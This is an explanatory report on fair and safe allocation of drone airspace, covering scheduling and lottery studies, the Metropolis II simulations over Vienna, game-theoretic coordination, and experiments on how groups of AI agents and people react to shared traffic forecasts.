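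*Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) found that compression reduced planned delay by an average of 12.7%, or about 3.2 million minutes in the 18 months to July 1999. It estimates that airlines could have saved about half of this under the old system by swapping their own flights. Airlines also gave notice of cancellations 77 minutes earlier on average, 48 minutes before the scheduled departure rather than 29 minutes after it.

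Better incentives probably explain only part of that improvement. The new system also added a direct data link, whereas airlines could previously report a cancellation only by telephone or by substituting another flight. The earlier figure is also a reconstruction of what the FAA would have known without the new messages. Still, the link would have helped little if airlines had continued to lose out by reporting cancellations.

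Most drone deliveries have no published schedule, so a drone version would need some other basis for each operator's claim. Schedules also favour established companies, since long-term slots at the most congested airports go largely to the airlines that already held them. Compensation for returning a slot would be easier to copy, because the system only needs to identify who gave the slot up.

### Planning the flights together

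Instead of taking requests one at a time, a central planner can collect them and choose departure times for the whole group. Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Air Traffic Flow Management*, tried this with four simulated delivery companies over Toulouse. Their program looked for the schedule with the lowest value of

total delay cost + λ × number of reversals

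The planner counted each minute of delay in the air as three minutes of delay on the ground. A reversal occurs when a drone reaches a block of airspace ahead of another that was due there first. The weight λ sets how much priority the planner gives to keeping the original order.

With 25 flights an hour from each warehouse, a small λ reduced reversals from 0.54 to 0.23 per flight without increasing total delay. Several schedules can have the same total delay, and a planner that ignores order may not choose the fairest of them. Reducing reversals to 0.03 per flight increased total delay by 19%.

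Keeping flights in order is only one idea of fairness. An operator whose drone crosses several busy areas may care more about excess delay, meaning any delay beyond what the busiest of those areas would have caused alone. Penalising reversals increased average excess delay by as much as 17%. In an earlier paper, *Tradeoffs between Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management* (Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), the planner targeted excess delay directly. In heavier traffic, this cut average excess delay by 4.5% for a 3% increase in delay cost. Excess delay was also spread more evenly, with a standard deviation 27% lower.

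The planner needs flight details in advance. When it planned in windows of 15 or five minutes, delay costs rose, and they rose more with the shorter window. Planning one flight at a time, in order of departure, had the highest delay costs. *Incorporating optimization in strategic conflict resolution for UAS traffic management* (Tang and Xu, 2023) also found notably less delay with optimisation than with first-come, first-served. But an operator that files just after a window closes may have to wait for the next one, which is a serious drawback for a company that promises to deliver food in 15 minutes.

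Joint planning also gives operators new reasons to lie. In the 2021 study, each company could have its own λ. When both cared about excess delay, the one with the higher λ had less of it. If companies could choose their own weights, each would gain by exaggerating how much it cared. According to the 2020 paper, operators might also file fake missions or exaggerate the limits of their aircraft. For example, if an operator claims its drone cannot slow down, others have to avoid it. Chin and colleagues left the effects of such behaviour for later research, so their finding that fairness has only a small downside assumes honest operators.

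### Emergencies and lotteries

A search-and-rescue flight should not have to wait for a parcel delivery just because the delivery was filed first. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA, tested a system in which operators declared which of four priority tiers their flights belonged to. From lowest to highest, the tiers were deliveries, infrastructure inspections, urgent public safety missions and emergencies. A higher tier always took priority, and filing time decided conflicts within a tier.

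CNA simulated days with 50, 100 and 250 flights, running each case 50 times. At 250 flights, the tiers reduced cancellations among high-priority flights by 91%. They increased the overall share of cancelled flights by about 16%, because 232 of the 250 flights were ordinary deliveries. CNA defined the airspace as full when half of all flights were cancelled, and with tiers it reached that point somewhere between 100 and 250 flights a day.

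When an urgent flight displaces a delivery, that delivery moves to a later time, where it may conflict with another delivery, which then has to move as well. To limit this cascade, CNA tried an hourly lottery. Shortly before each hour, the software put that hour's requests in random order within each tier and scheduled them in turn. A request to fly in the current hour had to wait until the next.

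The lottery ends the advantage of filing hours ahead, because every request filed by the deadline has the same chance as others in its tier. In the simulations, it reduced cancellations by 84% compared with first-filed priority but increased the share of flights with changed plans by 86%. (One passage of the report says that changes also fell, but its detailed results and summary table both show an increase.) The pilots in live tests preferred the lottery because changes came at a predictable time, once an hour.

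The lottery is a poor rule for emergencies, however. The simulated emergency flights all filed 15 minutes ahead. If their departures were spread evenly over the hour, three quarters of them would have filed too late for the current hour and waited an average of 22.5 minutes for the next one. Counts of changed and cancelled flights do not measure how serious that delay is when someone is lost in the hills. CNA suggests studying a hybrid that would schedule emergencies immediately and use the lottery for everyone else.

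The live tests took place in Alaska in July 2025, with 20 flights in each planned scenario, five of them simulated. On one unscripted day, the pilots could choose when to file and fly, and all of them tried to schedule their flights as early as possible. Higher-priority flights kept displacing those of the pilot who played a commercial operator, who eventually combined several deliveries into one flight on a path that went outside the reserved volumes of airspace. This was one pilot on one day, but it shows how people can stop complying with a rule that puts them at a large enough disadvantage.

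Self-declared tiers are also easy to abuse. The report mentions that during the tests, because time was short, someone changed a flight's priority to "emergency" so that it could leave at once. That was harmless in a trial, but a commercial operator could do the same whenever it was running late, unless someone checked the claims afterwards and penalised false ones.

### Reservations that nobody needs

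First-filed priority also encourages operators to reserve more than they will use. Suppose a restaurant expects ten orders between noon and 1 pm but cannot tell when they will come. If departure slots are a minute apart and free to hold, its safest course is to reserve all 60 and release any it doesn't need at the last moment. Its drones then never wait, but its competitors can't plan any flights for that hour. An AI agent could do the same with restaurant tables or computing time, and could file and cancel dozens of bookings more easily than a person could.

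An operator might also reserve airspace to keep a rival out. Sachs and colleagues warn that companies could file oversized volumes, or hold busy corridors for long periods without a particular flight in mind. A larger volume overlaps more plans and requires more negotiation, which gives companies some reason to keep volumes small. But negotiation can also reveal something about a competitor's operations, so a company might not mind it. The paper suggests tying every reservation to a specific flight and basing its size on how accurately the drone can navigate. Someone would then have to check that the flights took place.

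Airports deal with hoarding by requiring airlines to use a minimum share of their slots, usually 80%. Under such a rule, the restaurant could reserve no more than 12 slots for its ten flights. But it would have to guess which 12 it would need, so the rule suits a company with a timetable much better than one that responds to orders. The rule might also lead an operator to fly empty drones to meet the minimum.

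Auctions make hoarding expensive. Sachs and colleagues discuss a proposal to sell exclusive rights to drone corridors, much as governments sell radio frequencies. The buyer would have the certainty it needs to invest, and could resell the corridor to a company that would use it better. But a rich company might also buy a corridor and leave it empty, if keeping a competitor out was worth more than the price. Requiring the buyer to use the corridor would help, as would selling rights for shorter periods. Shorter periods are harder to sell, though, because a single flight may need several pieces of airspace at once, and winning only some of them is no use to the company.

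A points system could limit claims without favouring the richest company. The US Army used one to decide who went home first after the Second World War, and hospitals use one to allocate organs for transplant. Drone operators might receive a budget of points and spend more of them on urgent flights, so an operator that called every flight urgent would use up its points sooner. The budgets are hard to set. Budgets based on past traffic protect the companies that arrived first, and if every operator gets the same number of points, a large company has a reason to register as ten small ones.

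## Simulated drone traffic over Vienna: central, mixed and distributed control

The rules used over Dallas and those in the fairness simulations settle conflicts between flight plans before take-off. In Metropolis II, a European project that ended in 2022, researchers tested how well such planning works in much denser traffic, and whether drones would do just as well by avoiding one another in the air. Their simulations of Vienna had between 1,660 and 8,290 flights on average, all scheduled to leave within an hour.

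### Three designs for one city

*Metropolis II* (Patrinopoulou, Daramouskas and colleagues, 2022) describes three designs, each produced by a competing team. Drones had to follow the streets over the city centre but could fly more freely outside it, where each team chose its own layout for the open airspace.

In the centralised design, one authority plans every flight as a path in space and time. Its software first finds each drone a good route as if no others existed, then runs a quick simulation to find pairs that would come too close. It tries to separate those pairs by height, using 16 layers of airspace. If three drones would cross the same junction at noon, for example, it puts them in three different layers, but if 17 would, at least one has to leave later or take another route. A finished plan does not change, so flights planned later have to fit around it.

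In the decentralised design, drones have no information about each other's plans. Each one picks a route, takes off, and changes speed or height when another drone gets in its way. Streets are one-way, with separate layers for cruising and turning. A central body still measures how busy the streets are and imposes speed limits, and drones can then choose a different route, but it does not keep any particular pair of drones apart.

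The hybrid design combines central planning with avoidance in the air. A central planner handles flights in order of their desired departure time, so an operator gains nothing by filing early. For each flight, it finds the shortest route and assigns the lowest free layer, or delays the flight if no layer is free. Once in the air, drones can avoid each other by changing speed or by moving into layers that the planner leaves mostly empty for this purpose.

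### Conflicts and intrusions

The researchers ran all three designs on the same traffic at five traffic levels, with nine randomly generated versions of each level. The drones cruised at 20 or 30 knots. Most carried parcels or food, but some flew emergency missions that operators announced late, and others closed the airspace around their destination when they arrived.

Drones had to stay at least 32 metres apart horizontally or 25 feet apart vertically. *Metropolis II*, the project's main results paper, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, distinguishes conflicts from intrusions. A conflict here is a predicted loss of separation, rather than an overlap between plans as over Dallas. The software extends each drone's current course in a straight line for ten seconds and checks whether two drones would come too close. An intrusion is an actual loss of separation.

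In heavy traffic, the decentralised design had about ten times as many conflicts as the other two, but roughly the same number of intrusions as the centralised one. The hybrid had the fewest intrusions at every traffic level. The project's full report, *D3.2 Concept Trade-off Report* (Badea, Morfin and colleagues, 2022), gives these figures:

| | Centralised | Hybrid | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
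| Conflicts per flight | Under 2 at every traffic level | Under 2 at every traffic level | About 2 in the lightest traffic, far more in the heaviest |
| Conflicts that did not become intrusions | About 60% | About 90% | Over 95% |
| Intrusions per 100 flights, worst case | 30–40 | About 10 | 30–40 |
| Flights too long for the battery | 1.5% | 18% | 2% |

The first two rows show how such different numbers of conflicts can lead to similar numbers of intrusions. At the second-highest traffic level, the centralised design had up to 5,300 conflicts for about 6,650 flights, or 80 per 100 flights. If 40% of these became intrusions, there would be 32 intrusions per 100 flights. A decentralised design with ten times as many conflicts would have 800 per 100 flights, but if its drones avoided an intrusion in 96% of them, there would also be 32 intrusions. In the decentralised design, a conflict is mostly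 a signal to move, so a high count does not in itself indicate danger.

The 95% figure overstates how well the drones resolved conflicts, though. In the centralised design, 60% of conflicts were false alarms that passed without any drone reacting. False alarms are common over winding streets, where a drone seldom flies straight for long. If the same share of the 800 conflicts were false, 320 would have been real, and the drones would have resolved 288 of them, or 90%.

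The centralised design also had the most near-collisions, in which two drones came within 1.7 metres horizontally and 0.75 metres vertically. When its plan failed, the drones kept flying. Patrinopoulou and colleagues had described a central back-up that would recompute routes during flight, but the simulated version did not include it.

Surprisingly, central planning was no safer than purely reactive avoidance even in runs without wind or rule-breakers, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project. Planning alone prevented nearly all collisions in the simulations by Evans and colleagues, but traffic there was much lighter and each flight's reserved volumes included a margin for error. The Vienna planner gave each flight a precise path and time in order to fit many more into the city, so small timing errors probably did more harm.

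None of the three designs would be acceptable as it stands. Even the hybrid's 10 intrusions per 100 flights would mean more than 800 intrusions in the busiest simulated period.

### Why the hybrid's lead is hard to interpret

The hybrid team's airspace layout also helped prevent conflicts, so its good safety record does not show that combining central planning with in-flight avoidance is three or four times safer than using either alone. The team laid out the open airspace as ring roads around the centre, and its planner penalised routes through the centre. Many drones therefore flew around the city in the same direction at similar speeds, which made conflicts between them rare. The centralised team divided the same airspace into hexagons, which created many three-way junctions and sharp turns.

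Badea and colleagues estimated how likely any two drones were to lose separation within 30 seconds. The table gives the results per million pairs.

| | Centralised | Hybrid | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open airspace | 88 | 6 | 37 |
| Over the streets | 75 | 52 | 84 |

In the open, where the layouts differed most, the hybrid's intrusion rate was about a fourteenth of the centralised design's. Over the streets, it was only 31% lower than the centralised rate and 38% lower than the decentralised one. The street results, in the second row, are a better guide to the effect of mixing central and distributed control, because all three teams had to work with much the same network there. With 400 drones over the streets there are 79,800 pairs, so these rates imply about six intrusions every 30 seconds under central planning, four under the hybrid and seven under decentralised control.

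Even the comparison over the streets is not quite fair. The hybrid kept about half of its layers free for avoidance, which left its planner half as much cruising space and may have reduced its capacity. Testing a centralised design with the same ring roads, or a hybrid with the hexagons, would have separated the effects of control from those of airspace layout, but the teams had developed each design as a whole.

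The researchers ran the hybrid again without the penalty on routes through the centre. Delays fell but were still longer than in the other two designs. There were more intrusions over the streets and fewer in the open. These runs covered only the two lightest traffic levels, with three repetitions each, and kept the ring roads, so they do not settle the question.

Badea and colleagues conclude that there is no clear choice among the three, although the project picked the hybrid for its live demonstrations. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre that led the hybrid team, recommends this kind of architecture for cities. The results support using both planning and avoidance, but they don't show that this particular hybrid is the one to build.

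### Who waits, and for how long

The hybrid's flights arrived on average at least ten minutes later than they would have on an ideal route. Most of that delay came from the detours, which pushed 18% of flights past the researchers' 30-minute battery limit. Departure delays added to this as traffic grew, and they rose steeply because each new flight had to fit around all the earlier ones. Average delays in the other two designs were much shorter and grew slowly.

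The decentralised design spread delay most evenly. The standard deviation of its delays was about 200 seconds and barely changed with traffic, because drones left more or less on time and all ran into similar trouble on the way. Standard deviation is a simpler measure of fairness than the delay-cost ratio that Evans and colleagues used, and it counts any unequal treatment as a fault. Part of the centralised design's uneven delay was deliberate, because its planner gave some missions priority. The hybrid spread delay more evenly than the centralised design in light and medium traffic, but less evenly at the two heaviest levels, when a few flights waited a very long time.

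In the decentralised design, the drones all preferred the shortest route, so they crowded into the same streets and junctions. As traffic grew, they spent more time slowing down for each other. Intrusions also rose faster than under central planning and were slightly more frequent at the highest traffic level.

### Wind and aircraft that ignore the rules

In the simulations, winds of 1, 3 and 5 knots did little harm to the centralised design, although a drone delayed by wind can meet another that the plan had kept clear of it. The centralised drones had a set time for each point on their route and adjusted their speed to keep to it. Badea and colleagues found that wind had no effect on the centralised design's intrusions, while Veytia and colleagues report an increase at 5 knots. The hybrid and decentralised designs had somewhat more intrusions as the wind rose, probably because their drones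 relied on changes of speed to avoid each other.

The simulated conditions were mild. The wind was the same everywhere and never pushed a drone sideways. The simulations also left out gusts between buildings, late departures and equipment failures, all of which could disrupt a precise timetable.

Another set of runs added 33, 66 or 100 "rogue" aircraft, which crossed the city centre, changed height at random and did not try to avoid other aircraft. Intrusions rose with the number of rogues in all three designs. The hybrid had the smallest increase, but its drones also spent less time in the centre, where the rogues flew about half of their route. Near-collisions rose most in the centralised design. Its delays stayed the same only because its drones never moved out of the way.

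Sudden closures of airspace caused similar trouble. When a drone arrived at its destination, it closed the area around it. The centralised planner allowed for these closures in advance, but its estimate of the timing was sometimes wrong, and other drones then flew through the closed area. Drones in the other two designs could look for a new route when a closure took effect, and they entered closed areas less often.

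### What a central planner must know and compute

A planner of this kind needs every flight's origin, destination and desired departure time. It also needs data on how fast each drone flies and turns, which areas are closed, and where the drones already in the air are.

The computation is just as demanding. With 8,290 flights, there are more than 34 million pairs to keep apart. Even if the planner chose only a layer for each flight, with 16 to choose from, it could arrange 100 flights in 16¹⁰⁰ ways, a number with 121 digits. No computer can check them all, so planners use shortcuts. *Metropolis II: Centralised and strategical separation management of UAS in urban environment*, a paper from the project, describes a central planner that chooses a path, a departure slot and a height for each flight to minimise total flying time. It could handle up to 6,300 flights in an hour, fewer than the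 average at the two highest traffic levels.

Central control also depends on infrastructure and reliable communication, as *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) points out. Metropolis II did not simulate a planner failure, so the effects described here are inferred from the designs. In the centralised design, drones already in the air could finish their flights as planned, but nobody could approve new flights or correct a faulty plan, and the drones had no means of avoiding each other. In the hybrid design, drones could still avoid each other and find a way around closed airspace. The decentralised design would lose only its speed limits and traffic information, so congestion would get worse. The federated system over Dallas falls in between, because each provider holds its own customers' plans.

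### Taking turns at an intersection

Drones may not need a citywide planner if most of the danger is at a few crossings. In *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols*, Murthy, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) took three rules that computers use to share a cable or a processor and tested them on six air routes that met at two intersections. All aircraft flew at the same height and could hover while they waited.

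The first rule comes from early Ethernet networks. An aircraft enters an intersection only if nobody from another route is moving through it. If two enter at the same moment, both stop and wait a random time between 4 and 400 seconds, and whichever finishes waiting first goes ahead. The second rule is the same except that the aircraft closer to the centre goes first, which usually avoids the random wait. Under the third rule, round robin, a controller at each intersection gives each route a turn of up to 400 seconds. The first two rules need no controller, because aircraft can detect each other from 1,350 metres away.

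All three rules eliminated violations of the 150-metre minimum distance, even with 25 aircraft on each route, but they increased delays. The longest flight times rose by up to 15% under the first two rules and by 60% under round robin, which made aircraft repeatedly wait their turn.

The researchers then made some aircraft ignore every instruction to wait. These runs had 15 aircraft on each route. Without any rule, there were 51 violations per run.

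| Rule | Flight time spent hovering, 5 aircraft per route | Same, 25 per route | Violations when 10% ignore the rule | Violations when 40% ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wait | 4.0% | 11.8% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Closest goes first | 2.4% | 10.8% | 2.98 | 6.36 |
| Round robin | 2.8% | 26.0% | 3.39 | 9.98 |

(The paper's text says that it counted violations between aircraft that complied and aircraft that did not, while the caption of its table refers to violations among those that complied. The text is probably right, since aircraft that follow the rule do not endanger each other.)

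The safety guarantee no longer held once some aircraft stopped complying, but the rules still gave compliant aircraft some protection. When 10% of aircraft ignore the rule, 18% of pairs contain one that complies and one that does not. If such pairs had no protection, as in Dallas-style planning, about nine of the 51 violations would remain between them. At 40%, about 24 would remain. All three rules left fewer violations than that. The random wait left far fewer, because an aircraft that follows it checks before entering and stops if another enters. Round robin did worst because an aircraft whose turn has come acts as if the others will stay out.

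The rules rely on aircraft being able to stop, but hovering uses a lot of energy. The simulation also assumed perfect detection and left out violations between aircraft on the same route, where one that ignores the rule might run into the back of a queue. Waiting usually takes far fewer resources for software, so this kind of rule suits agents sharing a server better than drones sharing a junction.

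### Advice that each user has reason to follow

The intersection rules work best if everyone obeys, but competing operators may obey only when it suits them. One answer is a coordinator that gives advice but cannot enforce it. The advice must be designed so that no operator gains by ignoring it.

*Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria* (Im, Yu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two aircraft that want to land on the same runway. Suppose an aircraft loses five points if it waits, and each loses 100 if both try to land at once. If they behave alike and cannot communicate, the stable outcome is for each to go ahead with a probability of 5%. An aircraft that goes ahead then loses 0.05 × 100 = 5 points on average, the same as if it waits, so neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. This is a Nash equilibrium, but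 a poor one, because both aircraft wait 90% of the time and leave the runway empty.

Now suppose the control tower tosses a coin and tells one aircraft to land and the other to wait. The aircraft told to wait knows that the other is about to land, so it would lose 100 points by disobeying instead of five by waiting. Under this scheme, which is a correlated equilibrium, the aircraft never try to land together, and each loses 2.5 points on average, half as much as before.

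The best correlated equilibrium is hard to find in larger games because the computer has to consider every combination of actions. With three runways and seven queues of aircraft, each queue has eight possible actions, which makes 8⁷, or about two million, combinations. The coin toss mixes two Nash equilibria, "A always lands first" and "B always lands first". Im and colleagues' shortcut, reduced-rank correlated equilibrium, finds a number of Nash equilibria and then looks for the mixture that best balances total delay and fairness.

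The method reduced average delay cost by 1.8% to 50.4% compared with Nash equilibria reached without coordination. This delay cost was at most 0.066% above that of the full calculation, but the full calculation ran out of memory beyond 512 combinations, so that comparison covers only small games. In larger games, the method found a shrinking share of the possible equilibria, and its results became less fair.

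*Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* (Im, 2026), an overview, describes the method's performance as close to that of central control. The 0.066% figure is not evidence for this, because it measures the distance from the best advice that users would willingly follow, and a planner who could give orders might do better than that. The coordinator also has to know what delay costs each user, information that airlines prefer to keep private. If its estimates are wrong, a user may gain by ignoring the advice. Im describes a version that allows for uncertain costs, but the more certain the coordinator wants to be that users will comply, the fewer schemes it can choose from.

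*Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) makes a more direct comparison with central planning. Here the users are sectors of airspace that shift flights' departure times to reduce their own overload. Each sector tries to minimise

its own overload + κ × the overload of all other sectors

where κ runs from 0, for a purely selfish sector, to 1, for one that cares equally about all. In tests with up to 10,000 flights, sectors that cooperated a little came close to the central planner's result with much less computation, provided that they followed a rule against creating new overloads. According to Im, even a very small κ helped substantially. One likely reason is that a sector often has several equally good ways to solve its own problem, and any concern for its neighbours is enough to make it choose the least harmful one.

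However, a selfish operator has no reason to adopt even a small κ. Im suggests that an authority could give operators a reason by imposing a tax, which it would raise when voluntary adjustments fell short. This would bring back a central body, but it would set only a single number and leave the flight plans to others.

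## Fifty agents and two roads: what a shared forecast does

The coordinators in Im's schemes give each user its own advice. With a status page, a queue length or a traffic forecast, everyone reads the same message and decides alone how to respond. In August and September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues tested how populations of AI agents react to such messages and compared the agents with groups of people.

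### The game

Their experiment is a congestion game, in which users choose among shared resources and how well a resource serves each user depends on how many others choose it. The economist Robert Rosenthal, who introduced these games in 1973, proved that each has at least one Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If users switch one at a time, and only when it makes them better off, they will always reach one. They may not reach one if they all move at once, as the commuters in this experiment do.

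Each day, 50 commuters choose between two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, its travel time in minutes is

20 + 80n/N

A nearly empty road therefore takes about 20 minutes, and a road with everyone on it takes 100. If p is the share of commuters on the first road, the average travel time is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80(p² + (1 − p)²)

Now let d be the deviation from an even split, so that p = ½ + d. The two squares add up to ½ + 2d², and the average becomes

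60 + 160d²

An even split gives the lowest possible average travel time, 60 minutes. It is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would be the 26th driver on the other road and would take 61.6 minutes. A 40:10 split raises the average to 74.4 minutes. If every commuter tossed a coin, the expected average would be only 60.8 minutes, so a population can come close to the best average without any information.

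### Four broadcasts

The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each agent saw the rules, the road it had taken and its travel time on each of the last five days, and the day's traffic broadcast. The researchers also asked each agent to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate. The researchers tested each of four broadcasts in ten runs of 60 days and measured the results from day 6 onward.

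| Broadcast | Median travel time (minutes) | Average share on the busier road | Agents changing road each day | Agents choosing the previous day's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 73% | 66% | 69% |
| A tip identifying the emptier road | 64 | 63% | 71% | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 96% | 7% | 4% |

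With no broadcast, the agents reacted to their own slow days. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other. The next day, all 29 on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. From then on, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, and the traffic jam moved with them.

Publishing yesterday's travel times reduced these swings, and the tip reduced the average travel time further. The tip seems to have worked because only about half the agents followed it, and this game rewards a nearly even split. When the researchers added yesterday's travel times to the tip, 82% of agents followed the tip and the average rose to 80 minutes, worse than with either message alone.

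### Why nobody moves to the empty road

Under the warning, nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush to the other road that never happened. If the split is 47 to 3, each of the 47 agents takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. One that switched alone would be the fourth driver on the other road and would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving almost 69 minutes. The split is therefore far from equilibrium, yet only 7% of agents changed roads on a typical day. In groups of 20, the few that reached the emptier road usually left it the next morning, when the new broadcast again identified it as the emptier road and repeated the warning.

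The forecast was wrong day after day because the agents believed it. The researchers continued all ten runs to day 100, and the pattern persisted in every one. Giving agents their full travel history instead of five days did not help. Even when the broadcast included the previous day's travel times, which showed that the other road had been much faster, the average travel time fell only to 86 minutes.

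The instruction to consider other drivers' reactions may have made agents more likely to outguess one another, but it cannot explain the gap between 64 and 95 minutes because the prompt contained it in both cases. The wording of the warning also mattered. One paraphrase left the average at 95 minutes, another reduced it to 83, and a more emphatic version put nearly all the agents on one road.

### Models that reason, and models that reason alike

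The researchers repeated the last two broadcasts with other models and settings, using five runs for each. The first row shows the results for the original setting with the same five starting conditions.

| Model | Average minutes, tip | Average minutes, tip and warning | Followed the tip | Followed it despite the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 55% | 4% |
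| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 | 5% | 7% |

The warning made agents less willing to take the emptier road in every row but the last, where they were already avoiding it. The size of the damage and the effect of the tip alone both varied widely. A tip that was nearly ideal for GPT-5.4 mini left Claude and Gemini agents averaging 85 and 78 minutes.

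Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini cope with the warning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, did worst at its default setting, medium reasoning. Its agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 88% of their explanations of their responses to the tip, compared with 61% for the older model. These explanations may not reflect how the model really decided, but they suggest that the agents anticipated other drivers' reactions without needing the warning. Such anticipation helps an agent only if most of the others don't anticipate the crowd in the same way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), in which agents recommended songs after seeing which were popular, also found that reasoning models herded less than others but did not reliably correct themselves.

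Even broadcasting plain travel times can do harm. Ezaki and colleagues ran the same game with a simple learning program that estimates each road's travel time and usually picks the faster one. Its travel time averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast and 91 minutes when yesterday's travel times were broadcast, because its copies all responded to the same figures. The same broadcast had helped GPT-5.4 mini.

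### Changing the message, or warning only some

A population can leave the crowded road quickly if the message changes. On day 31 of five fresh runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with yesterday's travel times. Between 96% and 100% of agents then chose the road that had been almost empty, so the jam moved there and the average travel time that day was 94 to 100 minutes. The swings died down over the following days, and the average from day 36 to day 50 was 67 to 74 minutes. The opposite change was just as abrupt, with no agents choosing the emptier road on the first day of the warning.

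Sending different messages to different agents avoided some of this crowding. In groups of 20, the researchers gave the tip and warning to some agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. The median travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with 5 warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

The two messages push agents in opposite directions. About 69.5% of those who see travel times choose the previously emptier road, compared with 3.8% of those who see the warning. If a share x of agents receives the warning, and each group keeps its usual response, the share on that road is

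0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x

which equals one half when x is about 0.30. In groups of 50, the best result came with 12 agents warned, or 24%, and an average of 63.5 minutes. The formula predicts 60.2 for that case, because it ignores day-to-day variation and any change in behaviour when the groups mix.

Giving everyone the plain tip produced almost the same average, 64 minutes, and was simpler. The mixture is interesting mainly because it combines two messages that each do worse alone. But the right proportion depends on how the current model responds, so a mixture that a publisher tuned for one model could be badly wrong after an update.

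### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20 for 40 days. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and six saw the tip and warning. Both sets averaged about 62 minutes, the same as groups of 20 would average by tossing coins. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

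As far as the results show, the people were no better than the agents at predicting traffic, but they differed from one another. Some consistently took the emptier road and others consistently avoided it, and across each set of groups these tendencies almost cancelled out. Nearly all the agents given the warning avoided the emptier road. The people and the agents were not tested under quite the same conditions, because the people earned a bonus for short travel times and their instructions did not ask them to think about how other drivers would react.

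Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, with everyone given the tip and warning. They knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Group average (minutes) | People choosing the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 | 83% |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 | 91% |

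The last row is close to what arithmetic predicts. If all 15 agents crowd onto one road, their trip takes 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes, and if all five people take the other, theirs takes 40. The people could do almost nothing more to even out the traffic. They helped the agents a little, since a group of 20 agents averages 96 minutes, but the people got most of the benefit.

People exploited the agents without understanding them. When asked afterwards what share of their group had been automated, they guessed 63% on average when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They mostly switched roads after a slow day and stayed after a fast one. The groups that needed more people filled up first, so differences between early and late arrivals could have affected the comparison. But every group with 15 agents was less balanced than any group with fewer.

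The burden can also fall on people. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, where 40% of the simulated vehicles were autonomous. When these vehicles learned to choose routes selfishly, they increased everyone else's travel times by 1.7%. Adding a social component to their objective cut the increase to 1.1% and left the autonomous vehicles better off too. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024), another simulation, found that people might be worse off when a fleet minimises its own total travel time.

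The most likely reason for the difference is which side adapts. The vehicles in Ingolstadt learned from repeated trips, while the GPT agents kept making the same choice despite long delays. A group average would hide the problem in either case. Someone who hands a booking or a commute to an agent might get a worse result because the agent is predictable. They might never find out, because the service as a whole would appear to be running well.

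### What to publish to agents

A second experiment by the same researchers is closer to the choice a computing service faces. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server could process six jobs a round, and the other could process two. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting then all moved back. The group finished sooner when the agents could not see the counts.

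But hiding request counts can also waste capacity. In another version, the larger server failed and then recovered, while an out-of-date status report still showed it as down. When the counts were hidden, groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents never tried the recovered server, and 74% of jobs missed their deadline. When the counts were visible, one agent's success could alert the others, and only 20% of jobs missed their deadline.

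When nine jobs remained and the servers had room for eight, the researchers told every agent that the larger server had just completed a request. This news led four of the five models tested to send nearly all nine jobs there, so the larger server completed six and the smaller one sat idle. An agent that went to the larger server had a two-thirds chance of success, while one that went alone to the smaller server would have been certain to succeed.

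Giving each agent something different to read helped. A private random number, with no explanation of its purpose, raised the average number of completed jobs from 6 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5 to 7.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol did worse than with no number and Gemini only slightly better. Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use the numbers until the researchers added a rule for them. A partial rule, which sent agents with a number below 0.22 to the smaller server and left the rest free to choose, raised Haiku's average from 6 to 7.33 jobs. A complete rule also sent the others to the larger server. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and averaged 7.46 completed jobs. With Luna, the complete rule worked no better than the partial one.

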